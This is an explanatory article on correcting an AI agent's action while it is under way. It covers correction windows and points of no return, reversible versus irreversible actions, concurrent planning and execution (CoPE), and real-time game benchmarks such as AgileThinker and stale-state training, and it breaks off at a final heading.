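# Correcting an AI agent's action after it has begun

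## What it means to correct an action already under way

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, treats any AI system as an agent if it has tools for acting, such as running code, calling another program or messaging another agent. A robot that moves on a model's commands is an agent too. Choosing an action takes time, and an agent usually finishes choosing before it acts. In some situations, such as when a car ahead brakes or a game moves on to its next frame, the agent has to act before it has finished examining its choice. If the choice turns out to be wrong, the outcome depends largely on whether anyone or anything can still change the action while it runs.

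People correct themselves in mid-action often enough for psychologists to measure it. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) asked four volunteers to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and reach for a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but on a fraction of trials the hand still swerved midway to the other target. Delays in seeing and moving add up to about 400 milliseconds, so the brain was still processing the last evidence from the dots when the hand started.

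Deliberation is the reasoning or search by which an agent decides what to do. *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset Depend on the State of the Motor System* (Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek, 2021) notes that the traditional account puts deliberation first, then commitment, then movement, but that recent evidence fits this order poorly. In the paper's experiment, deliberation was still under way when the action began. Designers of AI agents face the same overlap between deliberation and action, with longer delays.

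### Before an action, during it, and between one action and the next

Suppose an agent has to email a customer, book a meeting room and send out invitations. It can rewrite the email before sending it. It can recall the email while the mail program is still holding it. Or, once the email has gone, it can book a different room from the one it had planned. People call all of these a change of mind, but they require very different things of the agent.

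Rewriting a draft changes nothing outside the agent. Any system that reasons before it acts can be interrupted at this stage, and researchers can study such interruptions without having the system act. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes experiments that interrupt a model's reasoning partway, either to demand a quicker answer or to add new facts about the task. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, explain why correction is easy at this stage. They distinguish an agent's working record (its context and beliefs) from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the record to an earlier point, but changes in the world may not be reversible.

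Calling back an email while it is being sent means changing a single action partway through, a problem robots face constantly. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and other readings into motor commands. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that also take instructions in words. They compute an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot then executes in order. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) shows why such a robot can't simply pause to compute. One policy, π0, aims to issue 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, but the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds. OpenVLA, a larger model, needed 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had tuned it for speed. At 50 commands a second, that delay spans sixteen commands. If the robot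 keeps moving while it computes, it will execute the commands due in that time regardless of the result, so a correction can change only the later part of the movement.

Booking a different room changes the later steps of a course already begun. This is the typical situation for a language-model agent that calls tools. The model writes text that includes requests to run programs, and the surrounding software runs them and returns the results. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes each turn as optional reasoning, then an action, then an observation. The action is usually over by the time the observation arrives, so the agent can only adjust the next one. The revised plan also has to account for what the earlier steps have changed. The need for revision may come from a user. In the web tasks of *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), people add, revise or retract requirements while the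 agent is working, and the progress it has already made stays in place.

The division by type of agent is rough. A robot laying a table has to rethink later steps as well as adjust its movement. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey comparing computer-using agents with robots, gives the example of dragging a slider on a screen, which requires adjustment along the way much as reaching does. Slow tool calls can also be corrected while they run. The design in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) holds sensitive calls until confirmation arrives, and can change or withdraw a call that has started but not finished. Language models playing real-time games fall between the two types, because their individual moves are brief but the game doesn't pause. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found agents executing plans for positions that no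 longer existed.

### How long a correction has, and what comes after

Feedback latency is the time between a change in the world and the moment the agent, or whoever corrects it, learns of the change. The point of no return is the moment after which no available correction can prevent the outcome in question. The correction window runs from the start of the action to that moment.

The phrase "the outcome in question" matters in that definition because one action can have several points of no return. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports an experiment in which people could cancel a movement they had chosen if a stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If the signal came later, they moved anyway. Burk's volunteers, though, redirected their hands well after setting off. The two findings are compatible because it can be too late to prevent a movement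 but still early enough to keep the hand from reaching the wrong target. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the point of no return probably shifts from trial to trial and that it may be impossible to tell, on a single trial, whether it has passed. A correction that relies on the last few milliseconds of an average window will therefore sometimes fail.

Once the window has closed, the question becomes one of repair. A reversible action is one whose effect on the world someone can undo exactly, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable action has no exact undoing, but a further step can make the result acceptable at a cost: the agent cancels a booking and pays the fee. An irreversible action allows neither, at least at a tolerable cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is the plain example. (Zhai and colleagues give these classes a formal treatment,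 with a further class for actions that change nothing.)

Writers don't always classify the same action the same way. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI with contributors from industry and universities, lists sending communications as irreversible. Either classification can be right, depending on the email, because a follow-up can correct a wrong date but can't undo the leak of a password.

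Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as its example. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and a different rule about emails would change the figure. Even a low rate per action can make an irreversible action likely over a long task. If irreversible actions occurred at random at that rate, a course of 100 actions would have a better than even chance of including one. This is only an illustration, because irreversible actions surely don't occur at random.

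### The timing condition

For an action that nobody can repair, everything rests on the correction window, and a simple sum shows whether a correction can fit inside it:

time to notice the error + time to choose a correction + time for it to take effect < time left before the point of no return

Time is measured from when the action becomes wrong, which may be at its very beginning. The time to notice includes the feedback latency and any further time needed to recognise that the information signals an error. The inequality is a bookkeeping tool for examining where the time goes, and is not based on a published theorem.

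Suppose an agent submits an email that contains a mistake, and the mail program holds it for ten seconds before sending it. Cancelling takes one second, and the agent keeps checking the message during the hold. If it notices the mistake and decides to cancel at second six, the cancellation finishes at second seven and the message isn't sent. If it decides at second 9.5, the cancellation would finish at second 10.5, after the message has gone out. Both decisions are correct and both come before the message is sent, but the second comes too late to be carried out.

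A decision to cancel has to come before second nine, because cancelling takes one second and the point of no return is second ten. The left side of the inequality already includes that second, so subtracting it from the time left would count it twice. The time left is shorter if the error arises late. If the message had been right at first and become wrong only at second seven, when the customer withdrew the order, three seconds would remain, leaving less than two for noticing and choosing.

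Gmail lets users cancel an email shortly after they press "Send". Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists cancellation periods of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail delays sending the message for this period, after which it can't be retrieved. The same guide warns that undoing may fail when the connection is poor, so a cancellation does not always take effect within a fixed time. A longer delay would give users more time to cancel, but it would also hold up every correct message.

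Car makers use a similar condition. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments' guidance for one of its control chips calls for checks that detect a fault and bring the chip into a safe state within that interval. The designers settled the response in advance, so choosing it takes almost no time. An agent that has to reason about what to do instead needs time for that choice, a delay the chip mostly avoids. The time available before harm is hard to determine even in this well-regulated field. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) observes that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but currently rely on subjective judgement to say when the hazard begins.

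A correction must meet the condition to prevent the outcome, but meeting it doesn't make the correction a good idea. Cancelling a bid one minute before the deadline because of a spelling mistake may meet the condition but lose the contract. Black and colleagues give a physical example. A robot arm is following a chunk of commands that takes it over an obstacle while the policy computes a new chunk that goes under. Either path would have been fine from the start. But the new chunk arrives seven steps later, when the arm is already on its way over, and switching to it requires a violent acceleration unlike anything in the policy's training. Averaging the two paths softens the jolt but also produces poor movements. Continuing over the obstacle would have been better, even though the correction came in time. People seem to take the difficulty of switching into account. Burk and colleagues found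 that volunteers changed course less often when the targets were further apart, and in the best-fitting model they needed more evidence before doing so.

A safe alternative must also still exist. Stopping works for an email, but a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil can't safely cut power to its motors if that would make it drop the pan. Engineers who build backup controllers, which are simpler systems that take over when the main one might cause harm, call a system's state recoverable if the backup can still keep the system safe from there.

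### Who makes the correction

The most direct way to correct an action is for the agent to do it through its own continuing reasoning, since it already has the unfinished thought and no one has to be told anything. The weakness is that the agent is judging the wrong action with the same reasoning that chose it. Some evidence suggests that agents do check themselves in practice. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Most of the reasons Anthropic lists for these stops, such as offering a choice of approaches or seeking approval, concern actions that haven't happened yet, so this is better evidence of caution between steps than of correction during one.

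A second system can watch an agent as it works. Partnership on AI describes automated monitors that do this and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. Responding to an error may take longer than detecting it. *AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling agents' safety incidents, times checking and responding separately. Checking took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while containing and repairing the damage typically took about as long as the agent's own work. However, checking was timed only from when a rule fired, so the figure excludes any time when an error was present but no rule had caught it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* also warns that a checker that shares sensors, training data or an underlying model with the agent may make the same mistakes, even if they are separate programs.

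A person can supply what neither program has, such as the fact that the customer meant the other Springfield office. The difficulty is mostly in noticing the mistake, because the person has to be watching. By default, Claude Code users approve each action beforehand. Anthropic found that experienced users switch to automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newcomers, and interrupt in about 9% of turns, against 5%. They have moved their supervision from before the action to during the work. That is reasonable where a mistake leaves time to react, but some mistakes don't. For those cases, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer becomes a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented.

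Even a prompt interruption works only if it reaches the component carrying out the action. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running tool-using agents. A user can cancel a whole turn or a single tool call, and the software passes the cancellation on to the tools that support it. A tool without that support may well finish its work after the conversation has stopped, so a test of correction has to examine more than the agent's reply. *Voice Agents* (2026) proposes a test for spoken assistants in which a user begins a request, the agent starts to plan, and a later phrase rules the plan out. The evaluators would then trace what the agent revised or cancelled, and whether any action had already affected the outside world before the correction took effect.

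## A planner that starts before its plan is complete

Automated planning provides the simplest case of acting before deliberation ends. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. In the models below, the world is fully predictable, so an early action can go wrong only because the planner hadn't finished the search that would have exposed the mistake.

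Planners traditionally ignore the time that search takes and count time only from when the finished plan begins executing. That works for a factory schedule prepared overnight, but not when search uses up time the agent needs to carry out the plan. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a plan that involves taking a bus. The plan is useful only if the planner completes it and the agent chooses it in time to catch the bus. Each candidate plan therefore has its own expiry time, and working on one leaves less time to complete the others.

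Situated temporal planning, introduced in 2018, accounts for the time that passes during search, but it still requires a complete plan before the first action. The planner may therefore have to choose which partial plan to work on. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two partial plans for reaching an airport, one by train and one by taxi. Each needs five more minutes of search, and both expire in six minutes. A planner that divides its time equally between them completes neither, so it should give almost all its time to one.

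If each plan needs seven minutes instead, no way of dividing the six minutes works. The agent can reach the airport only if it sets off before it knows the whole route.

Concurrent planning and execution allows this. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, express the difference as a rule about times. In situated planning, no action may start before the planner has output the last action of the plan. In concurrent planning, each action only has to start no earlier than the moment the planner outputs that action. A robot cooking dinner can put a large pot of water on the stove while it is still working out the rest of the meal, and the time the water takes to boil no longer has to fit between the end of planning and dinner. (Language models face similar deadlines. In the simulated laboratory tasks of *Late but Valuable* (2026), a fallback action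 replaces any answer that arrives too late.)

### Earlier ways of mixing planning and action

Planners have acted on incomplete plans for decades, usually for other reasons. Elboher and colleagues cite Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, as an early example of alternating between planning and acting to cope with uncertain results or missing information. They trace the idea of moving before the search is complete at least to real-time A*, a search method Korf published in 1990. Real-time search requires the agent to act at set times, whereas the agent in the 2023 model chooses when to act and can always wait.

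Later robot systems such as IxTeT-eXeC and ROSPlan joined a planner to a program that carries out plans and reacts to events. Coles and colleagues object that these systems didn't address plans that expire during the search. *Planning Time to Think*, by Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), came closer by letting a planner choose a long action to gain time for search before a crucial decision, but it didn't handle deadlines either.

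Another approach is to plan the corrections in advance. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) describes a planner called Cassandra, whose plans contain branches, such as taking one avenue and switching to another if the first is blocked. During execution, the agent only has to find out which branch applies and follow it, so choosing a correction takes little time. But Cassandra must be given every source of uncertainty and its possible outcomes beforehand, and it plans for all those that affect the goal. This adds work before the agent starts, when an agent with a tight deadline has the least time. Pryor and Collins called their implementation too slow for practical use.

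### The choice between searching and starting

The model of Elboher and colleagues, called CoPE for short, leaves out the details of the search. It contains a number of partial plans, each of which the planner could complete with more work. For each plan i it uses four quantities:

- Hᵢ is the list of first actions, which the planner already knows. For the train plan this is just "ride the train".
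- Mᵢ describes how much search the plan still needs. Mᵢ(t) is the probability that t minutes or fewer will be enough.
- Rᵢ is the time the unknown rest of the plan will take to carry out.
- Xᵢ is the time by which the plan has to reach its goal.

The rest of the plan must begin by Xᵢ − Rᵢ, which the paper calls the induced deadline. The planner has only probabilities for this deadline until it finishes searching on that plan, because the last action it adds may be slow.

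At each moment the agent either gives the next unit of search time to one of the plans or dispatches an action, which means starting the next known action in one of those plans. Search can continue while the action runs. The agent performs one action at a time and can't interrupt it. Once an action starts, every plan that doesn't begin with the actions taken so far becomes invalid.

Let Bᵢ be the time at which the agent begins the rest of plan i. It can't come before the search on that plan is finished, or before the agent has carried out everything in Hᵢ. The objective is then to choose searches and actions so as to

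maximise P(Bᵢ ≤ Xᵢ − Rᵢ for at least one plan i that is still valid)

The agent maximises the probability of completing some plan and carrying it out in time. All plans carried out in time count equally, whatever resources they use.

Elboher and colleagues work through a fuller version of the airport example. The agent has to be at terminal C in 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes and takes 22. There is a 20% chance that the agent must then take a ten-minute bus ride, which would make it late, and the planner needs eight minutes of search to find out whether the bus is necessary. The taxi takes two minutes to call and 20 to drive. Payment is equally likely to take one minute or ten, and completing this plan is equally likely to need four minutes of search or eight.

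An agent that waits for a complete plan can't use the train, because it needs eight minutes of search and has only six. The taxi works only if the search ends after four minutes and payment is quick, since even with quick payment the agent must call the taxi by minute seven. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The best CoPE policy also begins by searching on the taxi plan for four minutes. If that produces a plan with quick payment, the agent calls the taxi. Otherwise it takes the train and works out the rest of the route on board. The chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

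Boarding the train removes the six-minute limit and lets the search continue for the whole ride, without changing the amount of thinking. For the same reason, an agent with only 25 minutes to reach the terminal has a 0.5 probability of arriving in time if it takes the taxi before it knows how it will pay, but no chance if it waits.

### How a reversible step can still close off other plans

An agent can reverse a train ride by riding back, but both journeys take time. If the agent leaves at minute six, it arrives at minute 28. Even if a return train left at once and took another 22 minutes, the agent would be back at minute 50, long after the taxi plan had expired. Elboher and colleagues make this point to show that early action is risky even when every step can be reversed. An action is classed as reversible if its effects on the world can be undone, regardless of how much time has passed.

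The point of no return for the taxi plan therefore comes when the train leaves, although nothing irreversible has happened. From then on, the agent can correct its course only by choosing the later steps well. If the search then shows that the bus ride is needed, the agent discovers its mistake when it has no alternative left.

This is a reason to wait as long as possible. One of the paper's theorems shows that when the induced deadlines are known, there is always an optimal "lazy" policy, which delays each action until waiting longer would make the plan late or break the rules. Acting sooner gains nothing in that case, and waiting keeps the other plans available. The proof doesn't cover unknown deadlines, and in a real environment it is dangerous to aim for the last possible moment.

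### What it takes to compute the choice

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that solves all cases efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It is NP-hard because, when no plan has any known first actions, CoPE becomes an older problem already known to be NP-hard, that of dividing search time among plans that expire. CoPE remains NP-hard even when the induced deadlines are known.

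It does simplify the problem, however. Any search that ends within its deadline then succeeds, so only the total search time aᵢ that each plan receives matters, and the probability of success is

1 − (1 − M₁(a₁)) × (1 − M₂(a₂)) × …

with one factor for each plan. The remaining difficulty is deciding when to act. If the start times of the actions are fixed, each plan has an effective deadline: either the moment an action incompatible with it begins or the moment the agent misses an action it needed. The planner can then divide the search time by dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer up from smaller problems. But the number of possible schedules of actions grows exponentially with the number of known first actions. Elboher and colleagues found manageable methods for two special cases, one where these lists of actions are short and one where all plans can tolerate the same delay.

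The approximations proposed for the general case include Max-LET and demand-execution. For each plan, Max-LET schedules the known actions as late as a pessimistic deadline allows and calculates the chance of success if search time is divided around that schedule. It then picks the plan with the highest chance. Demand-execution first chooses which plan to work on as if no action could start early. It then dispatches an action if that plan needs one right now to stay on time.

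The researchers tested these methods on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They first solved 10,000 puzzles to learn how much search and how many moves a position typically needs. From these statistics they built problems with 2 to 50 partial plans and set the deadline at four times the estimated distance to the solution. Moves lasted one, two or three time units, and longer moves increased the time pressure. They ran every method 100 times on each of ten problems per setting.

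With short moves, most methods usually succeeded. As the moves became longer, success fell more for methods that waited for a complete plan than for those that could start early. Among the most successful methods, only one version of Max-LET was fast enough to run repeatedly inside a planner. Demand-execution succeeded slightly less often but ran orders of magnitude faster. Computing the exact optimum gave the best results but became infeasible with more than two plans.

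These tests favored the model because the estimates were right by construction. The actual search times and deadlines came from the same distributions the methods had been given. The experiment therefore shows what early action can gain when the agent knows how long its thinking is likely to take.

### When the estimates are wrong

A real planner has to estimate how much search remains while it is still searching. Coles and colleagues (2024), several of whom also wrote the CoPE paper, report that such estimates can be far off, especially early in the search. A bad estimate wastes a little search in situated planning, but in concurrent planning it can make the planner start the wrong action, which they describe as frequently fatal.

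Their planner estimates the remaining search from how long options typically wait in its queue before it examines them. It estimates the deadline from a simplified version of the rest of the plan. In 2025, Coles, Karpas and colleagues explained in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values* that these simplified plans can mislead because they are much too optimistic, especially where the planner has searched least. A first action can look promising because the planner hasn't yet reached the obstacles that come after it, and the paper calls such actions "poisoned chalices".

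The 2024 paper treated search as a way to get information about the estimates. Suppose that starting the best available action now gives an estimated 60% chance of success, and that searching one step further before deciding gives 65% on average. The extra step raises the expected chance of success by five percentage points, so the agent should search first. An ideal agent would start an action only when no further search would raise that expected chance. Calculating the gain exactly is too slow, so the planner uses a rule of thumb. It starts an action if the estimated chance of success is higher than that of waiting by at least a set threshold, provided it has already explored the plans that follow from that action to a minimum extent. If an action looks good but hasn't been explored enough, the planner concentrates its search on the plans that follow from it.

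Coles and colleagues tested the planner on problems from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition where robots carry materials between factory machines to fill orders that each have a deadline. They simulated processors of different speeds by fixing how many search steps, or expansions, the planner could make per second. The 2025 paper repeated the comparison on the same 100 scenarios, running each with one, two and three robots at eight speeds from 10 to 1,000 expansions per second. It also introduced a planner that alternates between two queues, one favouring options that seem close to the goal and the other favouring options that matter for deciding what to start. The table gives the number of problems solved in 800 attempts with each number of robots.

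| Robots | Waits for a complete plan | 2024 planner | 2025 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 588 | 593 |
| 2 | 108 | 259 | 267 |
| 3 | 25 | 99 | 112 |

The results for the first two planners use the best settings for each speed, chosen after seeing the results. The 2025 planner uses a single setting throughout, with a dispatch threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.025, it solved only 569 of the one-robot problems, fewer than the planner that waits.

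Starting early clearly helped with two or three robots, where the search is larger, though most attempts with three robots failed under every method. With one robot it made almost no difference overall, but it made a large difference at some planning speeds. At 10 expansions a second, the 2024 planner solved 40 problems and the waiting planner 8. At 50, the 2024 planner solved 33, the new planner 30 and the waiting planner 85. At 100, the 2024 planner again solved more than the waiting planner, 90 against 74. The paper doesn't explain the reversal at 50. Premature commitment is a plausible cause, since the waiting planner could evidently finish most of those plans in time, but the result at 100 doesn't fit that explanation well.

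Further tests in the 2024 paper suggest that exploring before acting matters a good deal. The waiting planner did better at higher speeds with most of the exploration requirement removed. Changing the threshold mattered less to the 2024 planner. In the better of its two one-robot versions, a tenfold increase in the threshold raised the total only from 581 to 586. Requiring a larger predicted benefit offers little protection if the prediction is too optimistic.

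All these results come from simulations whose clock counts only search steps. The clock therefore leaves out the time the planner spends deciding whether to start an action, although according to the 2025 paper this reasoning takes too much computation to repeat at every step. The simulated actions also never fail or run late. Coles and colleagues acknowledge that they are a long way from using the method on real robots.

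### Learned budgets and fallback plans

Some newer agents learn from experience when more thinking is worthwhile, instead of estimating how long a particular search will take. In *When to Plan* (2026), an agent chooses between a quick learned reaction and a search that looks k steps ahead. A reaction takes one unit of time. A planned sequence takes k units to carry out and a further αk to compute, where α is the time assigned to each step of search depth. The planning time is therefore known before the search starts, but the agent carries out all k steps before choosing again, so it cannot correct the sequence partway through.

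In *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026), a robot that commits to a longer movement has more computing time for its next plan. This allows a better plan, but the longer commitment presumably delays any correction. *PACE* (2026) also lets a robot's planner keep reasoning while an action runs. It says earlier work on robots assumed that a robot must finish choosing an action before starting it, though the planning research described above had already abandoned that assumption.

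In August 2026 Coles, Karpas and colleagues, the group behind the 2024 and 2025 planners, examined the value of a fallback plan in *Situated Planning with Soft Goals*. The paper considers goals that an agent may leave unmet at a cost. In its example, the planner has time for only one of two searches. The safe search is certain to find a plan with a cost of 15. The risky search finds a plan with a cost of 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. Having no plan costs 100. Without a fallback, the risky search has an expected cost of 52.5, so the safe one is better. If the planner already has a plan with a cost of 20, the expected cost of the risky search falls to 12.5, and it becomes the better choice.

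In tests on adapted competition problems, the resulting planner often left fewer goals unmet than one without this reasoning. The average number of unmet goals fell from 3.8 to 2.0 on one problem with simulated rovers, but rose from 2 to 3 on one satellite problem. This planner still finishes planning before it acts, so the fallback plan remains available until it expires. If an agent starts acting earlier, its first action may invalidate the fallback plan.

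## Language models playing games that do not wait

The planner in the previous section worked under time pressure, but nothing unexpected happened while it searched. A real-time game keeps changing while an agent thinks, so an agent that thinks for a minute acts on a position that is a minute old. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, normally pauses three of them while the model thinks. When StarCraft, one of the three, ran without pauses, every model tested scored zero at the usual difficulty. At an easier level, every model scored perfectly with pauses, but only GPT-4o did so without them. Answering faster was not enough by itself, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 19.6 seconds per step and still did worse than GPT-4o, which averaged 27.2.

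### A clock that counts tokens

Results like these depend on how fast the model's servers are. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one after another. Their test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, advances a game by one step whenever the agent has had time to write a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default action.

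The gym has three games. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, and a collision sends it back to the start. In Snake the player eats apples that disappear after a while, and hitting a wall, an obstacle or its own body ends the game. In Overcooked the player cooks with a scripted partner that helps in randomly chosen ways.

The default action in Freeway and Snake is to keep moving in the same direction, while in Overcooked it is to stand still. An idle cook only loses time, but a snake heading for a wall will die if the agent thinks for too long. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) illustrates the same danger with Mario, who keeps following his last command and runs into an enemy while the model is still preparing its response.

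These games are slow by human standards. The agents had between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per step, and the model's servers took about 0.047 seconds per token, which corresponds to roughly 3 to 25 minutes per move, depending on the setting. The gym tests whether an agent can reason usefully while a situation changes, but it reveals little about reflexes.

### Quick answers, long plans, and a combination

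Wen and colleagues compared two simple kinds of agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and picks one move per step from the latest state of the game. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. It may keep thinking for several steps of the game before producing a list of moves. It then follows the list without checking the game again until it resumes reasoning. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) notes that a longer list delays the first possible correction, as committing to a longer movement does for a robot.

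AgileThinker, the design that Wen and colleagues propose, runs both models at once. The slow model reasons continuously about the position it was given. Towards the end of each step, the fast model receives the current position and everything the slow model has written, finished or not, and chooses a move. For example, if each step allows 8,000 tokens and 2,000 are reserved for the fast model, it starts after the slow model has written another 6,000. The fast model's instructions include a warning that the slow model's advice may be out of date.

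In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple at step 3. The move looked like a success at the time, but it made a crash three steps later unavoidable. The planning agent had worked out that this apple was a trap, but it was still thinking about the board from step 1 while the default action moved the snake left. It later followed its outdated plan into a wall. AgileThinker's fast model read the warning in the unfinished reasoning and turned towards a safer apple.

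### What the scores show

The researchers ran every agent 32 times in each setting, with eight versions of the game and four samples of the model's output for each. They scaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1. With 8,000 tokens per step, moving from easy to hard games reduced the reactive agent's average score from 0.89 to 0.15, and AgileThinker's from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the planning agent's average from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent always answered within 4,000 tokens, so its score didn't change.

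The table gives the medium-difficulty results for each game.

| Game | Reactive, any speed | Planning, 32,000 tokens | Planning, 4,000 tokens | AgileThinker, 32,000 tokens | AgileThinker, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Snake | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

AgileThinker did not always score best. In Snake, the planning agent beat it when there was plenty of time, and the reactive agent beat it when there was very little. In a repeat on hard games with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, AgileThinker at 4,000 tokens scored slightly below the reactive agent in Freeway (0.45 against 0.47) and clearly below it in Overcooked (0.45 against 0.52). The combination seems to help most when the slow model has time to find something useful but not to finish.

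Running two models also uses more computing power, which could explain the gain. To check this, Wen and colleagues made the two models take turns, so that together they produced no more tokens than a single agent. AgileThinker still scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked. It beat the reactive and planning agents by a wide margin in Freeway and Overcooked and by a smaller one in Snake. It also came first in all three games when they used a real clock with six minutes per step.

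A simpler method is to let the reasoning model think until the deadline and then cut it off. This scored about 0.01 on average, against 0.39 for the reactive agent. R1 usually hadn't produced a usable move when the software cut it off, so the game fell back on the default action.

It is less clear how far a fast model should trust reasoning about an earlier position. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents built on two small Qwen models kept notes from their earlier reasoning. When a later event made a note wrong, agents that did not reason again responded little to the event, while agents that reasoned again before acting adjusted to it. AgileThinker's fast model gets the current position and some room to think about it, and this experiment suggests that both are important. The evidence is indirect, though, because the tasks were different.

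### How an old observation causes a wrong move

Suppose a model is playing Frogger, a game much like Freeway, and the board advances every 50 tokens the model generates. The model sees that the lane above the frog is clear and reasons for 150 tokens about whether to enter it. During that time the board advances three times and a car arrives in the lane. The model answers "up", which was right for the board it had read, and the frog moves into the car.

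*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls this the stale state problem and traces it to how most agent software handles observations. The software adds a new observation to the model's context (the text it can read) only after the model has acted, so the model never sees the boards the game produces while it is thinking.

In their notation, H is the full history of the game, made up of states s, pieces of reasoning r and actions a. N is the set of steps at which the model produced no action. Ordinary software gives the model

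C = H without aᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, for every step i in N

so it drops both the missing action and the state that followed it. The correction is to drop only the missing action:

C = H without aᵢ, for every step i in N

Each new board then appears in the middle of the model's reasoning, and the model can change its answer before giving it. In the Frogger example, the model would see the car approaching after 50 or 100 tokens and could keep the frog where it is. (Robots have a similar problem with camera images that are already old when the movement starts.)

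*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that lets a model take in new input while it thinks, with no further training. The method handles the user's input, the model's private reasoning and its public answer as three streams that can all grow at the same time. The paper tests it on mathematical and commonsense questions, however, where a short delay does no harm.

### Training a model against the clock

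Schneider and colleagues went further and trained a model in games that didn't wait. Each step of their loop works as follows:

1. The model starts to generate reasoning and an action from its current context.
2. The game waits for a fixed interval, Δ, measured in tokens.
3. If the action is ready, the game applies it. Otherwise it records an empty action.
4. The game moves to its next state, and the software adds that state to the history.

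The loop repeats until the game ends. If Δ is long enough for the model always to finish, this becomes an ordinary turn-based game.

The training also raised the time pressure gradually, because models that faced the tightest clock from the start learned poorly. At training step n the interval was

Δₙ = Δ_start × ρ^⌊n/κ⌋, where ρ = (Δ_end / Δ_start)^(κ/N)

Here N is the total number of training steps, 640, and κ is the number of steps between changes, 40. The interval started at 1,600 tokens. For a final interval of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.81, so the model's time shrank by roughly a fifth every 40 steps.

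The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how well it played. It practised three versions each of Frogger and Snake, and they kept a fourth version of each for testing. In the unseen version of Snake, the snake had to eat numbered items in order. The next table shows the average reward in Snake. Each row adds a technique to those above it, and the columns give the number of tokens per step.

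| Training | Practised versions, 200 | 100 | 50 | Unseen version, 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based games only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + games that don't wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

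Practice in games that don't wait made the largest difference at the tightest setting. In the versions that had practised, showing the model new boards as they appeared helped a great deal at 200 tokens, but very little at 50 or 100 until the researchers also raised the pressure gradually. A model may have to learn to reason across several boards before it can benefit from seeing them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers never tried the gradual schedule without showing the new boards.

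The researchers also distinguished logic errors, where the agent made a bad move given what it could see, from real-time errors, where it failed to move before the situation changed. In the unseen version of Frogger at 50 tokens per step, the model trained on turn-based games lost every game to real-time errors. The model that had to answer within each step lost 75.8% of games to logic errors and won the rest. The model with all three techniques won 69.3%, lost 19.0% to real-time errors and lost 11.7% to logic errors. At 400 tokens, the model that had to answer within each step did slightly better than the model with all three techniques, winning 97.2% against 94.6%, so the benefit of choosing when to answer appeared only when time was short.

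### Two results for AgileThinker

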